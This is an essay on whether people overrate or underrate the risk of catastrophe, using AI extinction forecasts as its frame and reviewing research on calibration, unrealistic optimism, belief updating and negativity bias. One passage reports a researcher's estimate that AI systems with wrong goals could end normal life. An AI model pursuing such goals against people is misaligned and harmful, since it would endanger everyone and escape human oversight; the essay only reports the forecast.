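# Whether Human Judgment Errs Toward Optimism or Pessimism About Catastrophe

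## What would it mean to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about catastrophe?

In the autumn of 2026, the two sides of the argument about artificial intelligence (AI) accused each other of misjudging danger in general. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, treated the fear that AI will wipe out humanity as the latest in a century of failed predictions of catastrophe. Ten days later, the investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, argued that people stay complacent about a risk that feels abstract and remote, even when its probability is high.

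On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) later placed such forecasters in a long tradition of anxious people who band together and read current troubles as signs of the apocalypse. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, published by the campaign group PauseAI, attributes doubt about the danger to denial and to normalcy bias, the tendency to underrate a threat because life has so far gone on as usual.

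In principle, we can use evidence to test whether people are too optimistic or too pessimistic about catastrophe. But "too pessimistic" can mean several things, and some are much harder to test than they seem.

### Bias, noise and calibration

A bias is an error in a consistent direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate this with five friends who share a rifle at a shooting arcade. If all five shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, the team is biased, and one could predict roughly where a sixth shot would land. If the shots scatter around the target, the errors are noise, and nobody could predict the next one.

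If a few people overrate a danger, that is weak evidence that people in general do. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 10 per cent, and half of a crowd says 2 per cent while the other half says 18. Everyone is wrong, but the crowd has no bias because its average is right. If everyone instead answers between 20 and 30 per cent, the crowd is biased toward pessimism, and averaging more of its answers will not remove the bias. For this reason, *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a paper on combining forecasts, first removes the bias and then combines the forecasts to reduce the noise.

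A forecaster can also know too little. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a model that includes bias, information and noise, and applied it to four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Reducing noise played a surprising part in improving forecasts. So when a forecast of catastrophe or safety fails, bias is only one possible explanation.

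The usual check on numerical forecasts is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 possible disasters a 10 per cent chance, about 10 should happen. The forecaster was too pessimistic if only 2 happen and too optimistic if 30 do. Smaller differences can be due to luck. If the disasters are independent and each really has a 10 per cent chance, between 4 and 16 will happen about 97 per cent of the time, so a count of 7 is no sign of bias.

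Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts, as *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes: reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the part that measures calibration. To compute it, in the form that appears in *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, one sorts *N* forecasts into *K* groups by stated probability and compares each group with what happened:

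$$\text{REL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,(\bar{p}_k - \bar{o}_k)^2$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of forecasts in group $k$, $\bar{p}_k$ is their average stated probability, and $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of the events that happened. If 30 of the 100 disasters happened, the result is $(0.10 - 0.30)^2 = 0.04$; perfect calibration gives zero. Squaring removes the direction of the error, so measuring optimism also requires the sign of $\bar{p}_k - \bar{o}_k$. For harmful events, a positive gap means pessimism.

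Calibration alone has limited value, because someone who assigns every dam in the country the average failure rate will be well calibrated but will give a cracked dam the same probability of failure as a sound one. Resolution is the part of the score that rewards distinguishing between them.

### Warnings and what followed them

Most public warnings come without a number, and people judge them more crudely, by whether the harm arrived.

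| | Harm came | No harm came |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody warned** | A correct warning, and a miss if people ignored it | A false alarm, or a harm that action prevented |
| **Nobody warned** | A miss | An uneventful day |

A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. A miss is a harm that came without a warning, or after people ignored one. PauseAI gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 the engineer Roger Boisjoly fought to stop its launch because he knew that the shuttle would blow up if its seals failed. His superiors ignored his warning and the shuttle was destroyed, so their decision to launch counts as a miss even though Boisjoly was right.

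The box for a warning with no harm is hard to interpret. Mueller puts the political scientist Hans Morgenthau there, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. No such war came. Whether the warning was a false alarm depends on what would have happened if nobody had done anything about the danger, which nobody could observe. Morgenthau was wrong either way, because he had ruled out prevention. Somebody who had said only that nuclear war was likely unless governments acted might have been right. Mueller also quotes, with approval, a newspaper editorial's remark that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That remark fits a harm that was prevented at least as well as one that was never real.

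The table also leaves out probabilities. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues ten warnings, each giving a 10 per cent chance of harm, should expect about nine of the harms not to happen. Those nine warnings may all be false alarms in the sense above, even though the forecaster made no mistake. Many false alarms are therefore evidence of pessimism only if we have some idea how likely the warners said the harm was.

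### What people believe and when they act

Suppose a flood warning goes out, the true chance of a flood is 30 per cent, and two neighbours stay at home. Anna thinks the chance is 2 per cent and would leave if she thought it was 10. Ben thinks it is 30 per cent, but leaving would cost him a week's pay, so he would go only if he thought it was at least 50. Anna underestimates the risk, while Ben judges it accurately. If anything is wrong with Ben's choice, it is his decision threshold, the probability above which he considers acting on a warning worthwhile. A better forecast might persuade Anna to leave but would not change Ben's decision. A neighbour who leaves at every warning may overestimate the chance of a flood, or may just find leaving easy because a cousin inland has a spare room.

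Historical cases seldom show how likely decision-makers thought a catastrophe was, or how they weighed that risk against the alternatives. PauseAI attributes the Challenger decision to managers who did not want to believe Boisjoly. Managers who half believed him, but thought a delay would be worse than the risk, would also have launched.

Opinion polls measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, but not how likely it would have to be before they acted. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85 per cent of those who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People who call extinction likely and carry on as normal look complacent, but at face value they don't believe the risk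 is low. They may think that nothing they personally do would change the outcome, or they may tell a pollster "somewhat likely" without much conviction. Wiggins offers a third explanation, that a bland probability stirs no feeling, which is also about how people respond to a number they may well accept. PauseAI's charge of denial sounds similar, but it is about the belief itself and so calls for different evidence.

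### Where an estimate starts

Suppose an engineer has to estimate how likely a new dam is to fail within fifty years, before she has inspected it. She would naturally look at earlier dams. The ones she judges similar enough are her reference class, and the share of them that failed is the base rate. If that is 1 per cent (an invented figure), she can use it as her prior, the probability she starts from before weighing the evidence about this particular dam. If she then found cracks in the concrete, she would raise her estimate, using a formula called Bayes' rule to calculate by how much.

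If she looks only at earth dams on soft ground, the base rate might be 5 in 100. Her dam belongs to both classes, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which one she should use. A prior can also come from theory or a hunch rather than a base rate.

Whether an estimate of AI risk seems biased depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Mueller groups current warnings with earlier predictions of the end of civilisation, none of which has come true (PauseAI concedes the same about predictions of the end of the world). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, group AI with electricity and the internet. A high estimate of extinction risk will seem biased to somebody who starts from either class, but not to somebody who rejects both.

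### Optimistic about what?

People can also disagree because they are answering different questions. The shorthand "p(doom)", for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, hides many of these differences. The essay *varieties of doom* is by someone who used to give a figure of 12 per cent, with the caveat that "doom" combined several concepts.

Published estimates vary greatly in the severity and timing of the outcomes they cover, so the percentages alone can't show which forecaster is most pessimistic. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is for the death of all humans within ten years. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) compares it with the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's estimate of perhaps a 20 per cent chance that, within a single year, AI systems with the wrong goals will end normal life. Shlegeris's outcome includes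 death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war. According to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates.

The same probability can imply an annual risk several times higher or lower, depending on the time span it covers. A 10 per cent chance over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1 per cent a year. Wiggins asks readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear power with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone over fifty years, which is about 0.2 per cent a year.

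How powerful a technology becomes is a separate question from how much harm it does. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous". Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more capable, and that each time it did. Pinker could have been wrong about AI's power all three times and still be right that capable systems will not kill everyone. The businessman Stephen Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, expects powerful AI to bring "the most magical age in human history" and not extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a calmer view for a different reason. They reject both utopian and dystopian pictures because both assume something close to a superintelligent separate species.

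A forecast can also be about oneself or about society. A smoker may correctly estimate the national death toll from smoking and still expect to escape it. Human extinction is different because it would kill everyone, so a person who expects it soon but also expects to reach old age cannot be right about both.

One person can err in both directions at once. A householder by a river might put the chance of a flood in the next ten years at 40 per cent when it is really 20, and expect £5,000 of damage when a flood there typically does £50,000. She is too pessimistic about probability and too optimistic about severity. Her expected loss is £2,000 when it should be £10,000, so she is too optimistic overall, though a survey that covered only the chance of a flood would have classed her as an alarmist. Positions in the AI debate are mixed in the same way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026),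 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, but dismisses extinction as an absurd fantasy, so neither "optimist" nor "pessimist" describes him well.

### A forecast of something that has never happened

Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave a 10 per cent chance of extinction will be able to claim they were "90 percent right". He has a point, but survival would not prove them wrong either. A forecaster who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance gives survival a probability of 0.90, while one who gives it a 1 per cent chance gives survival 0.99. Survival is thus only 1.1 times as probable on the second forecast, so observing it barely favours that forecast over the first. Their Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.0001, both excellent.

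Calibration has to be judged over a group of forecasts, because a single event can only show a frequency of 0 or 100 per cent. Even with ten independent events that each have a true chance of 10 per cent, there is about a 35 per cent chance that none will happen. Extinction forecasts are also hard to check because nobody would be left to record the ones that came true, so anyone checking will find that extinction has not happened yet.

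In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker as calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right if he means that no observation could show such a number to be calibrated, and the same objection applies to a forecaster who says one in a million. People can check these forecasts only indirectly, by looking at how the same forecaster did on questions that have been settled, or at whether the steps that the forecast depends on are happening. A good record on elections and oil prices is some reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent, but we can only guess how much of that skill carries over to an event with no precedent.

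## Do people underestimate the bad things that could happen to them?

Researchers can check people's expectations of ordinary misfortunes, such as lung cancer, job loss and car crashes, against what happens, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction. Psychologists have studied these expectations for more than forty years, and most have concluded that people think bad things are more likely to happen to others than to themselves. Daniel Kahneman called optimism "the most significant of the cognitive biases", a verdict that Harris, de Molière and colleagues set out to challenge in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017). The evidence for the bias is weaker than its reputation suggests, and much of it has little bearing on catastrophe.

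### Safer than one's classmates

The psychologist Neil Weinstein started this line of research in the late 1970s. For *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), he asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. Some events were good, such as owning a home or living past 80, and others were bad, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. Overall, the students rated their own chances as above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones.

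The students could not all be right. Their differences from the class's average risk must add up to zero, because the total amount by which some fall below the average equals the total by which others exceed it. If a class's answers add up to less than zero, at least one student is wrong. The answers alone don't show which students are wrong, since a non-smoker who rates her risk of lung cancer as below average is probably right.

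More than half of a class can be above average. Most people, for example, have more than the average number of legs, because a few people have fewer than two. With rare diseases, a small number of people carry most of the risk, so most people's risk is below average. *Optimistic bias*, a guide from the US National Cancer Institute, notes that a majority can be below the mean if the distribution is highly skewed. So a survey in which most people call themselves safer than average does not by itself prove that people underestimate their risk. Weinstein's test works only if the answers capture how far above or below the average each person is.

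People can rate their own risk below that of their peers and still overestimate it. Suppose students put their own risk of a heart attack at 30 per cent and their classmates' at 40, when the true figure is 20 per cent for everyone. They are too pessimistic about heart attacks, even though they show comparative optimism, the judgment that one's own risk is lower than that of similar people. In *Taking stock of unrealistic optimism* (2013), Shepperd, Klein, Waters and Weinstein tried to clear up the confusion between these judgments by separating four types of optimism. Optimism can be absolute, meaning that it conflicts with the facts, or comparative, and researchers can look for either kind in an individual or a group.

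| | In one person | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | A student expects a mark of 70 and gets 55 | A class expects 70 on average and gets 62 |
| **Comparative** | A heavy smoker rates his risk of lung cancer as below average | A class rates its own risk, on average, as lower than the average for the class |

Absolute optimism is the kind that matters for catastrophe. If a town's residents underrate floods, they will build their flood wall too low, whatever they think of their chances relative to their neighbours. But the great majority of studies have measured comparative optimism in groups, mainly because it is easier. A researcher would have to wait fifty years to learn whether students underrate their risk of heart disease, but can ask them in an afternoon how their risk compares with their classmates'.

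### How unbiased answers can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011) criticized this method in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, which reuses Weinstein's title. They showed that unbiased people can produce his pattern of answers for purely statistical reasons.

Part of the trouble comes from the answer scale. Studies since Weinstein's have typically used one that runs from -3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Take a disease that 5 people in 100 will get, and imagine that everyone somehow knows whether they will be among them. The 95 who will stay healthy have no risk at all, against an average of 5 per cent, so they might reasonably answer -1. The 5 who will fall ill answer +3, the highest number on offer. The mean is

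$$\frac{95 \times (-1) + 5 \times 3}{100} = -0.8$$

By the usual standard this group is optimistic, although nobody in it has made a mistake. For the answers to balance, each of the 5 would have had to answer +19. Harris and Hahn call this scale attenuation. It seems to matter in practice too. Harris and colleagues cite an experiment by Otten and van der Pligt that found more comparative optimism on a scale from -4 to +4 than on one from -100 to +100.

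A second difficulty, minority undersampling, arises because studies question only some of the population. If 5 in 100 people will get the disease, a random group of 20 should contain one future patient on average. About 36 per cent of such groups will contain none, and only about 26 per cent will contain two or more. A single small sample is more likely to have too few future patients than too many, and having too few makes the group's answers lean toward "less likely than average", even on a scale without limits. Over many studies this should mostly cancel out, because groups with too many patients are less common but further from the average. Undersampling alone is therefore a poor explanation for a result that researchers find repeatedly.

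Base-rate regression starts with an honest mistake about how common an event is. Nobody can guess a frequency below zero, so errors about a rare disease tend to be overestimates. Suppose 5 in 100 people will get the disease but everyone believes the figure is 20. Everyone also knows their family history, which is worrying for 80 per cent of those who will get the disease and 20 per cent of those who won't. Out of 100 people, 4 of the 5 future patients and 19 of the other 95 will have a worrying history. If they all start from 20 per cent and apply Bayes' rule correctly, those 23 people will put their own risk at 50 per cent, and the other 77 will put theirs at about 6 per cent. The average of these estimates is about 16 per cent, which is more than three times the true average risk. The standard method would still class this as comparative optimism, because it is lower than the 20 per cent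 they would give the average person.

This shows that the method cannot distinguish biased people from unbiased ones, so people may still be biased. Harris and Hahn concluded that the existence of the bias was in question. *Taking stock of unrealistic optimism* replied that the criticisms apply mainly to comparative optimism in groups, and that even there they are less damaging than they seem. Harris and colleagues accept that their argument covers only this type, but point out that most of the research has addressed it.

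### Rare events and common ones

Questions about rare good events can help distinguish the statistical account from real optimism. If the method pushes answers about all rare events toward "less likely for me", people should seem pessimistic about their chances of becoming rich or famous, just as they seem optimistic about rare misfortunes. Real optimists would instead rate their chances of wealth and fame as above average.

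In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (2004), Kruger and Burrus asked 50 students at the University of Illinois to compare their chances of experiencing 28 events with those of the average person on their course. Half the events were desirable and half were not. Each half included common events and rare versions of much the same thing, such as gaining five pounds in the next ten years or in the next week, or having a car accident or a boating accident. For 27 of the 28 events, the students thought themselves more likely than average to experience the event if it was common and less likely if it was rare. They therefore looked optimistic about rare bad events and common good ones, but pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. However, the pessimism about common bad events was weak, and was statistically significant for only two of the seven.

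Kruger and Burrus attribute the pattern to egocentrism, which can produce it without wishful thinking. A student who wonders whether she is more likely than others to catch flu thinks mostly about herself. She decides that she is, because she expects to catch it, and forgets that everyone else probably will too. She decides that she is less likely than others to have a boating accident because it is unlikely to happen to her, and forgets that it is unlikely to happen to anyone.

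This could still have been the skewed-distribution problem in another form. So in a second study, 101 students compared themselves with the student at median risk, who is more at risk than half of the students and less at risk than the other half. Even a skewed distribution can't put more than half of a group below its median. The same pattern appeared for 35 of 36 events, which suggests that people do make an egocentric error in addition to the statistical artefacts, provided that the students understood this unusual comparison.

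A little ordinary optimism also remained. Kruger and Burrus's first group of students estimated their own chances and the average person's separately, and the difference between the two showed optimism about every category of event, including the common bad ones. Even for rare good events, the difference was slightly in the students' own favour, which neither egocentrism nor Harris and Hahn's statistics would lead us to expect. Small changes in the wording of the question can greatly affect the results. In *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias*, Price, Pentecost and Voth found that comparative optimism can grow or shrink as events become more common, depending on whether people compare themselves with others directly or give two separate estimates.

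Harris and colleagues reused Weinstein's design with 102 women at Cardiff University and a list of 40 events that included more rare pieces of good luck. On a scale from -5 to +5, the students rated themselves as less likely than average to experience both the bad events, by 0.32 points, and the good ones, by 0.46. How common they thought an event was explained 58 per cent of the variation in ratings between events, and how much they wanted it to happen explained no additional variation. The most "optimistic" result on the list was for marrying a film star, which the students considered very rare and, on balance, slightly undesirable. In a small follow-up with seven common bad events, another 84 students rated themselves as more at risk than average.

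This method tends to find optimism about rare bad events whether or not there is any, and catastrophes are rare bad events, which is a reason for caution about surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* reports answers from more than 8,600 people, who on average thought themselves less likely than others to catch the virus and, to a smaller degree, less likely to fall seriously ill with it. In *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, the share of people who rated their own risk as lower than other people's ranged from 49 per cent in Switzerland to 63 per cent in Italy. Samples this large remove the undersampling artefact but not the others. Many respondents also had a decent reason for their answer, since somebody who hardly left the house in April 2020 really was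 safer than average. Respondents to the first survey thought they had a good deal of control over whether they got infected but little over how ill they would be, and this accounted for part of the difference between the two judgments.

### Looking for wishful thinking directly

To get round these problems, Harris and colleagues ran four experiments in which everyone had the same information about the risk. In one, 96 students read about a hospital where a deadly virus had contaminated some of the beds. They saw a grid of black and white squares, in which the black squares were contaminated beds, and estimated the chance of being put in one. Half imagined that they were the patient, and the other half that the patient was a student called Sarah. If people think bad things are more likely to happen to others, the estimates for Sarah should have been higher. They were slightly lower, though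 the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The next experiment recruited 389 Americans online and added a harmless version of each event for comparison. For example, a container dropped from the air might poison a city's water supply and kill thousands of people, or it might only make the water taste slightly different. People again did not rate events as less likely when they themselves would be affected, but they rated the same physical event as more likely when its consequences were terrible. Psychologists have found this severity effect before, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that people generally play down frightening possibilities.

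The last two experiments used real money. Participants estimated the chance of drawing the one red counter from a bag of six at least once in four tries, putting the counter back each time. Some of them would lose £5 if it came out. In the first version, estimates averaged 46 per cent when there was £5 to lose, whether for the participant or for another player, and 37 per cent when nothing depended on the draw. The correct answer is about 52 per cent, so both groups guessed too low, and the prospect of a loss brought estimates closer to the truth. In a dice game in the previous experiment, people guessed too high, averaging 23 per cent when the answer was 13. The second version of the counter experiment, which had better controls, did not reproduce the general severity effect, but people with their own £5 at stake thought the loss more likely than people judging somebody else's game did.

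These results count against a general urge to believe oneself safe, but the experiments may have been poorly suited to detecting it. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* cites a review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd that found weaker comparative optimism under certain conditions, including when people have no control over the event. Participants in these experiments could not influence which counter came out of a bag or which hospital bed was free. A driver who underrates her chance of a crash because she thinks she is skilful would show no bias in any of these games. The stakes were imaginary or very small. Participants were also given information that people in everyday life have to look for and can therefore avoid.

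### Good news and bad news

Another kind of experiment, introduced by Sharot, Korn and Dolan in 2011, measures how people change their beliefs instead of how they compare themselves with others. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes the task. Participants estimate their chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events in their lifetime, such as illness or robbery. After each estimate they see how often the event happens to people in their population, and later they estimate each chance again. A figure of 30 per cent is good news to someone who first said 40 and bad news to someone who first said 20. Researchers found that people shift their estimates further after good news than after bad. If that is right, it would explain how people stay optimistic even though they repeatedly learn the facts.

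Shah, Harris, Hahn and two colleagues disputed this in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016). One of their objections is that the experimenters may mistake good news for bad. A careful man might put his own chance of being robbed at 10 per cent and the average person's at 40 per cent. He then learns that the average is 30 per cent. Because this is higher than his estimate for himself, the experimenters record it as bad news and expect him to raise that estimate. But he has learned that robbery is less common than he thought, so he should lower it.

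How much safer is a matter of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *E* is his estimate for himself and *B* his estimate for the average person, the likelihood ratio implied by what he knows about himself is

$$LR = \frac{E/(1-E)}{B/(1-B)}$$

Multiplying the odds for the true average of 30 per cent by this man's factor of one sixth gives him a new risk of about 7 per cent. If he correctly lowers his estimate from 10 to 7 per cent, the experiment will record that he moved the wrong way after bad news.

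Garrett and Sharot replied that such cases are few, and that the asymmetry persisted in two earlier studies when researchers sorted the news by what people had believed about the average. But in their own later experiment, about a quarter of the trials they analysed would have changed category under that rule.

Shah's team also argued that perfectly rational people can show the asymmetry. Suppose a woman's odds are half the average. If she thinks the average risk is 40 per cent, she should put her own at 25. On learning that the average is 30, she should lower her estimate to about 18, a change of 7.4 percentage points. If she had thought the average was 20 per cent, she should have raised her estimate from 11 to 18, a change of 6.5, although her error about the average was the same size. For someone with higher odds than average, the imbalance runs the other way. The argument therefore depends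 on how people in these experiments see their own risk relative to the average. Shah's simulation made nearly all of its simulated people safer than average, with a mean ratio of personal to average odds of 0.70. Garrett and Sharot found a mean of 1.12 in their own data, close to the neutral value of 1, and reported that people departed further from the rational answer after bad news than after good. Their case seems stronger on this point.

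The other main objection concerned good events. When the event was pleasant, Shah's participants changed their estimates more after bad news than after good. This meant they revised further downward than upward for both pleasant and unpleasant events, which looks more like a statistical artefact than optimism. Garrett and Sharot traced the pattern to the choice of events. If most of the true frequencies are low, people have more room to guess too high than too low, so downward corrections are larger. In their simulations of people guessing entirely at random, Shah's list of frequencies produced a false asymmetry every time, while a list centred on 50 per cent did so in only 5 per cent of runs.

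They then ran a new experiment with a balanced list of everyday events, such as arguing with a relative in the coming month. For unpleasant events, the 142 participants changed their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the gap was much smaller, with averages of 8.7 and 7.8. The experimenters had excluded anyone whose questionnaire score suggested depression, more than a quarter of the people they recruited, because earlier work had found that depressed people respond more evenly to good and bad news. The figures therefore describe only people without signs of depression.

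Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) defended Harris and Hahn's position in *Optimism where there is none* by testing neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Hardly anyone cares whether these events happen, so if people still react more strongly to learning that one is less likely than they thought, desire cannot be the reason. Burton's group reported this stronger reaction. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data and found that the effect was clear in the first of the four experiments but mostly disappeared in the others. They also found no sign of it with 100 new participants and a balanced list of events. FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt to replicate Burton and colleagues' work.

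However, Burton's data hardly rule out a small asymmetry for neutral events. Over all 500 participants, three of the methods of analysis fell just short of statistical significance and a fourth showed an effect. Both sides have also relied mostly on their own lists of events so far. Newer work has not settled the question either. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, from 2025, simulates people who give extra weight to signs of a good outcome and checks whether they behave like Sharot's participants. A model like this can show how such a bias might work, but it assumes the bias exists.

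Suppose that Garrett and Sharot are right about everything. Their participants still moved about 60 per cent as far after bad news about unpleasant events as after good news, which is a long way from denial. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found that people commonly revise their beliefs too little, a habit that would slow them down whichever way the news pointed. And there is an important limit in one of Garrett and Sharot's own papers. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, also asked people to estimate how common various misfortunes were in the population. Here too people moved unevenly, but what they had believed beforehand was enough to explain it. Only for their own risk did the researchers find an asymmetry that they could not explain in that way. A warning about a shared disaster is closer to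 news about the population than to news about oneself, so even the experimenters who believe in biased updating have not shown that people discount such warnings. (People are often gloomy about society while hopeful about themselves, which also makes it risky to argue from one to the other.)

### Forecasts against results

The cleanest test is to compare people's predictions about themselves with what later happens to them. Exams suit this because the results come soon and are numerical. In one experiment, ninety psychology students predicted their marks for a final exam just before they saw the paper. Students in the bottom third of the class overestimated their marks by about 9 per cent and those in the middle third by about 5 per cent, while the top third were fairly accurate. As a group, the students were optimistic in absolute terms. Harris and Hahn's objections don't apply, because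 the result doesn't depend on how students judged their classmates and the scale left plenty of room for error in both directions. Students' predictions also tend to lean toward the marks they want, which suggests that wishes play some part.

But the optimism fades as the result approaches. Students who predict too high a mark a month before an exam become more realistic once they have sat it. As the professor hands back the papers, they predict lower marks than they earned. People seem to brace for the worst when they are about to learn the outcome. The same students would therefore look optimistic or pessimistic depending on when a researcher asked them.

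Smoking is the best example of optimism about something deadly. Weinstein's later paper *Smokers’ unrealistic optimism about their risk* (2005) found that smokers underestimate their risk of lung cancer compared with both other smokers and non-smokers. The comparison with non-smokers is stronger evidence because medical records show roughly how much smoking adds to the risk, and smokers as a group underestimate the increase. According to Garrett and Sharot, even Shah's team made an exception for smokers and sports fans when they called an optimism bias unlikely.

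The optimism that remains is fairly specific. It appears when people have some influence over the outcome, when the result is still some way off, and when they can find a personal reason to think the general figures don't apply to them. More than half of the smokers and former smokers in Weinstein's study believed that exercise undoes most of the effects of smoking. Such personal reasons are much harder to find for a danger that would strike everyone at once.

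## Do people think the world is worse, and getting worse, than it is?

People who are optimistic about their own health and exams can be pessimistic about everyone else. Psychologists who study this pessimism describe a negativity bias, the tendency to give bad events and news more attention and weight than equally strong good ones. Pollsters also keep finding declinism, the belief that society or the world is getting worse, whether or not that is true. If both are common, people who expect catastrophe may be making the same mistake about the future that they already make about the present. There is fairly good evidence that people make this mistake about some things, but much less evidence that it affects their forecasts.

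### How much extra weight bad things get

Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), divided negativity bias into four forms. They introduced it with the example of a cockroach, which ruins a good meal by touching it, while no delicacy can make a plate of cockroaches appetising. In the first form, bad things have more effect than good things of the same size, as when an economic downturn loses an American president's party votes but an upturn wins it almost none. Second, as events approach, bad ones grow worse faster than good ones grow better. Third, people have a richer vocabulary for what is bad than for what is good. Fourth, when good and bad are combined, the mixture seems worse than the sum of its parts. If someone finds losing $100 as unpleasant as winning $150 is pleasant, the two together should feel neutral, but Rozin and Royzman would expect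 that person to be disappointed. *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), reported a similar imbalance in close relationships, learning and everyday events.

None of this evidence is about how people judge probability. Rozin and Royzman also called negativity bias "far from universal" and cited a book of evidence for the opposite tendency. They describe the psychologist Guido Peeters's explanation of how both tendencies can exist together. Bad events are rarer than good ones, so it makes sense to expect good events while staying alert for bad ones. A pedestrian who assumes that drivers will stop, but jumps at the sound of a horn, is doing both. A person can therefore react strongly to bad news and still be too optimistic about what will happen.

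Other researchers doubt that the negativity bias is a general law. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Corns argues for abandoning the principle. *Implicit Negativity Bias Leads to Greater Loss Aversion and Learning during Decision-Making* cites a review that concluded the bias does not always arise.

Results are more consistent for news, at least on average. For *News, Politics, and Negativity* (2015), Soroka and McAdams measured the heart rate and sweat of 63 people as they watched real stories from Canadian television. The negative stories produced stronger and longer reactions. Soroka and other colleagues repeated the experiment in several countries and again found a stronger average reaction to bad news. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country and varied greatly from person to person, according to *News consumers differ widely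 in their preferences for negative or positive content* (University of Michigan Institute for Social Research).

Clicks are better evidence than heart rate of what people choose to read. The website Upworthy ran experiments in which it showed visitors different headlines for the same story at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering more than 53,000 headlines, in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. In relative terms, each extra negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39 per cent of the people who saw it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 per cent, or three more clicks for every 10,000 viewers. This is a slight preference,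 though it might matter to an editor with millions of readers, and Upworthy's headlines still contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

### Asking people about trends

In a 2015 YouGov survey, most respondents said that the world was getting worse. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) cites the survey and contrasts this belief with the progress that modern societies have made against poverty, illiteracy, violence and infant mortality. But the question is too broad for its answers to be marked right or wrong. A respondent thinking about the climate, or about a war that had just begun, may have had good reason to say "worse".

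A better test is to ask people about a single trend with a known answer, such as whether child mortality worldwide has risen, fallen or stayed about the same over the past thirty years. Random guessers would be right a third of the time. If only 15 per cent of the public got it right, the public would be doing worse than chance, so many people would have to share a false belief.

That belief isn't necessarily pessimistic, though. Somebody who assumes that nothing changes will answer "about the same" to every question. This person will look like a pessimist when asked about child mortality, which has fallen, and like an optimist when asked about carbon emissions, which have risen. People who are merely slow to notice change will therefore seem pessimistic on a quiz that covers only things that have improved. To find out which way people lean, a researcher also has to ask about things that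 have got worse.

Researchers have measured cooperation between strangers with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A review of 511 laboratory experiments found that cooperation rose between the 1950s and 2017, by 10 per cent according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘Moral breakdown is a fake problem’*. Yet Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, report that most people believe such cooperation has fallen, and that people still saw moral decline when they had a financial incentive to answer accurately. Believing that cooperation fell when it rose is pessimism, rather than just a failure to notice change.

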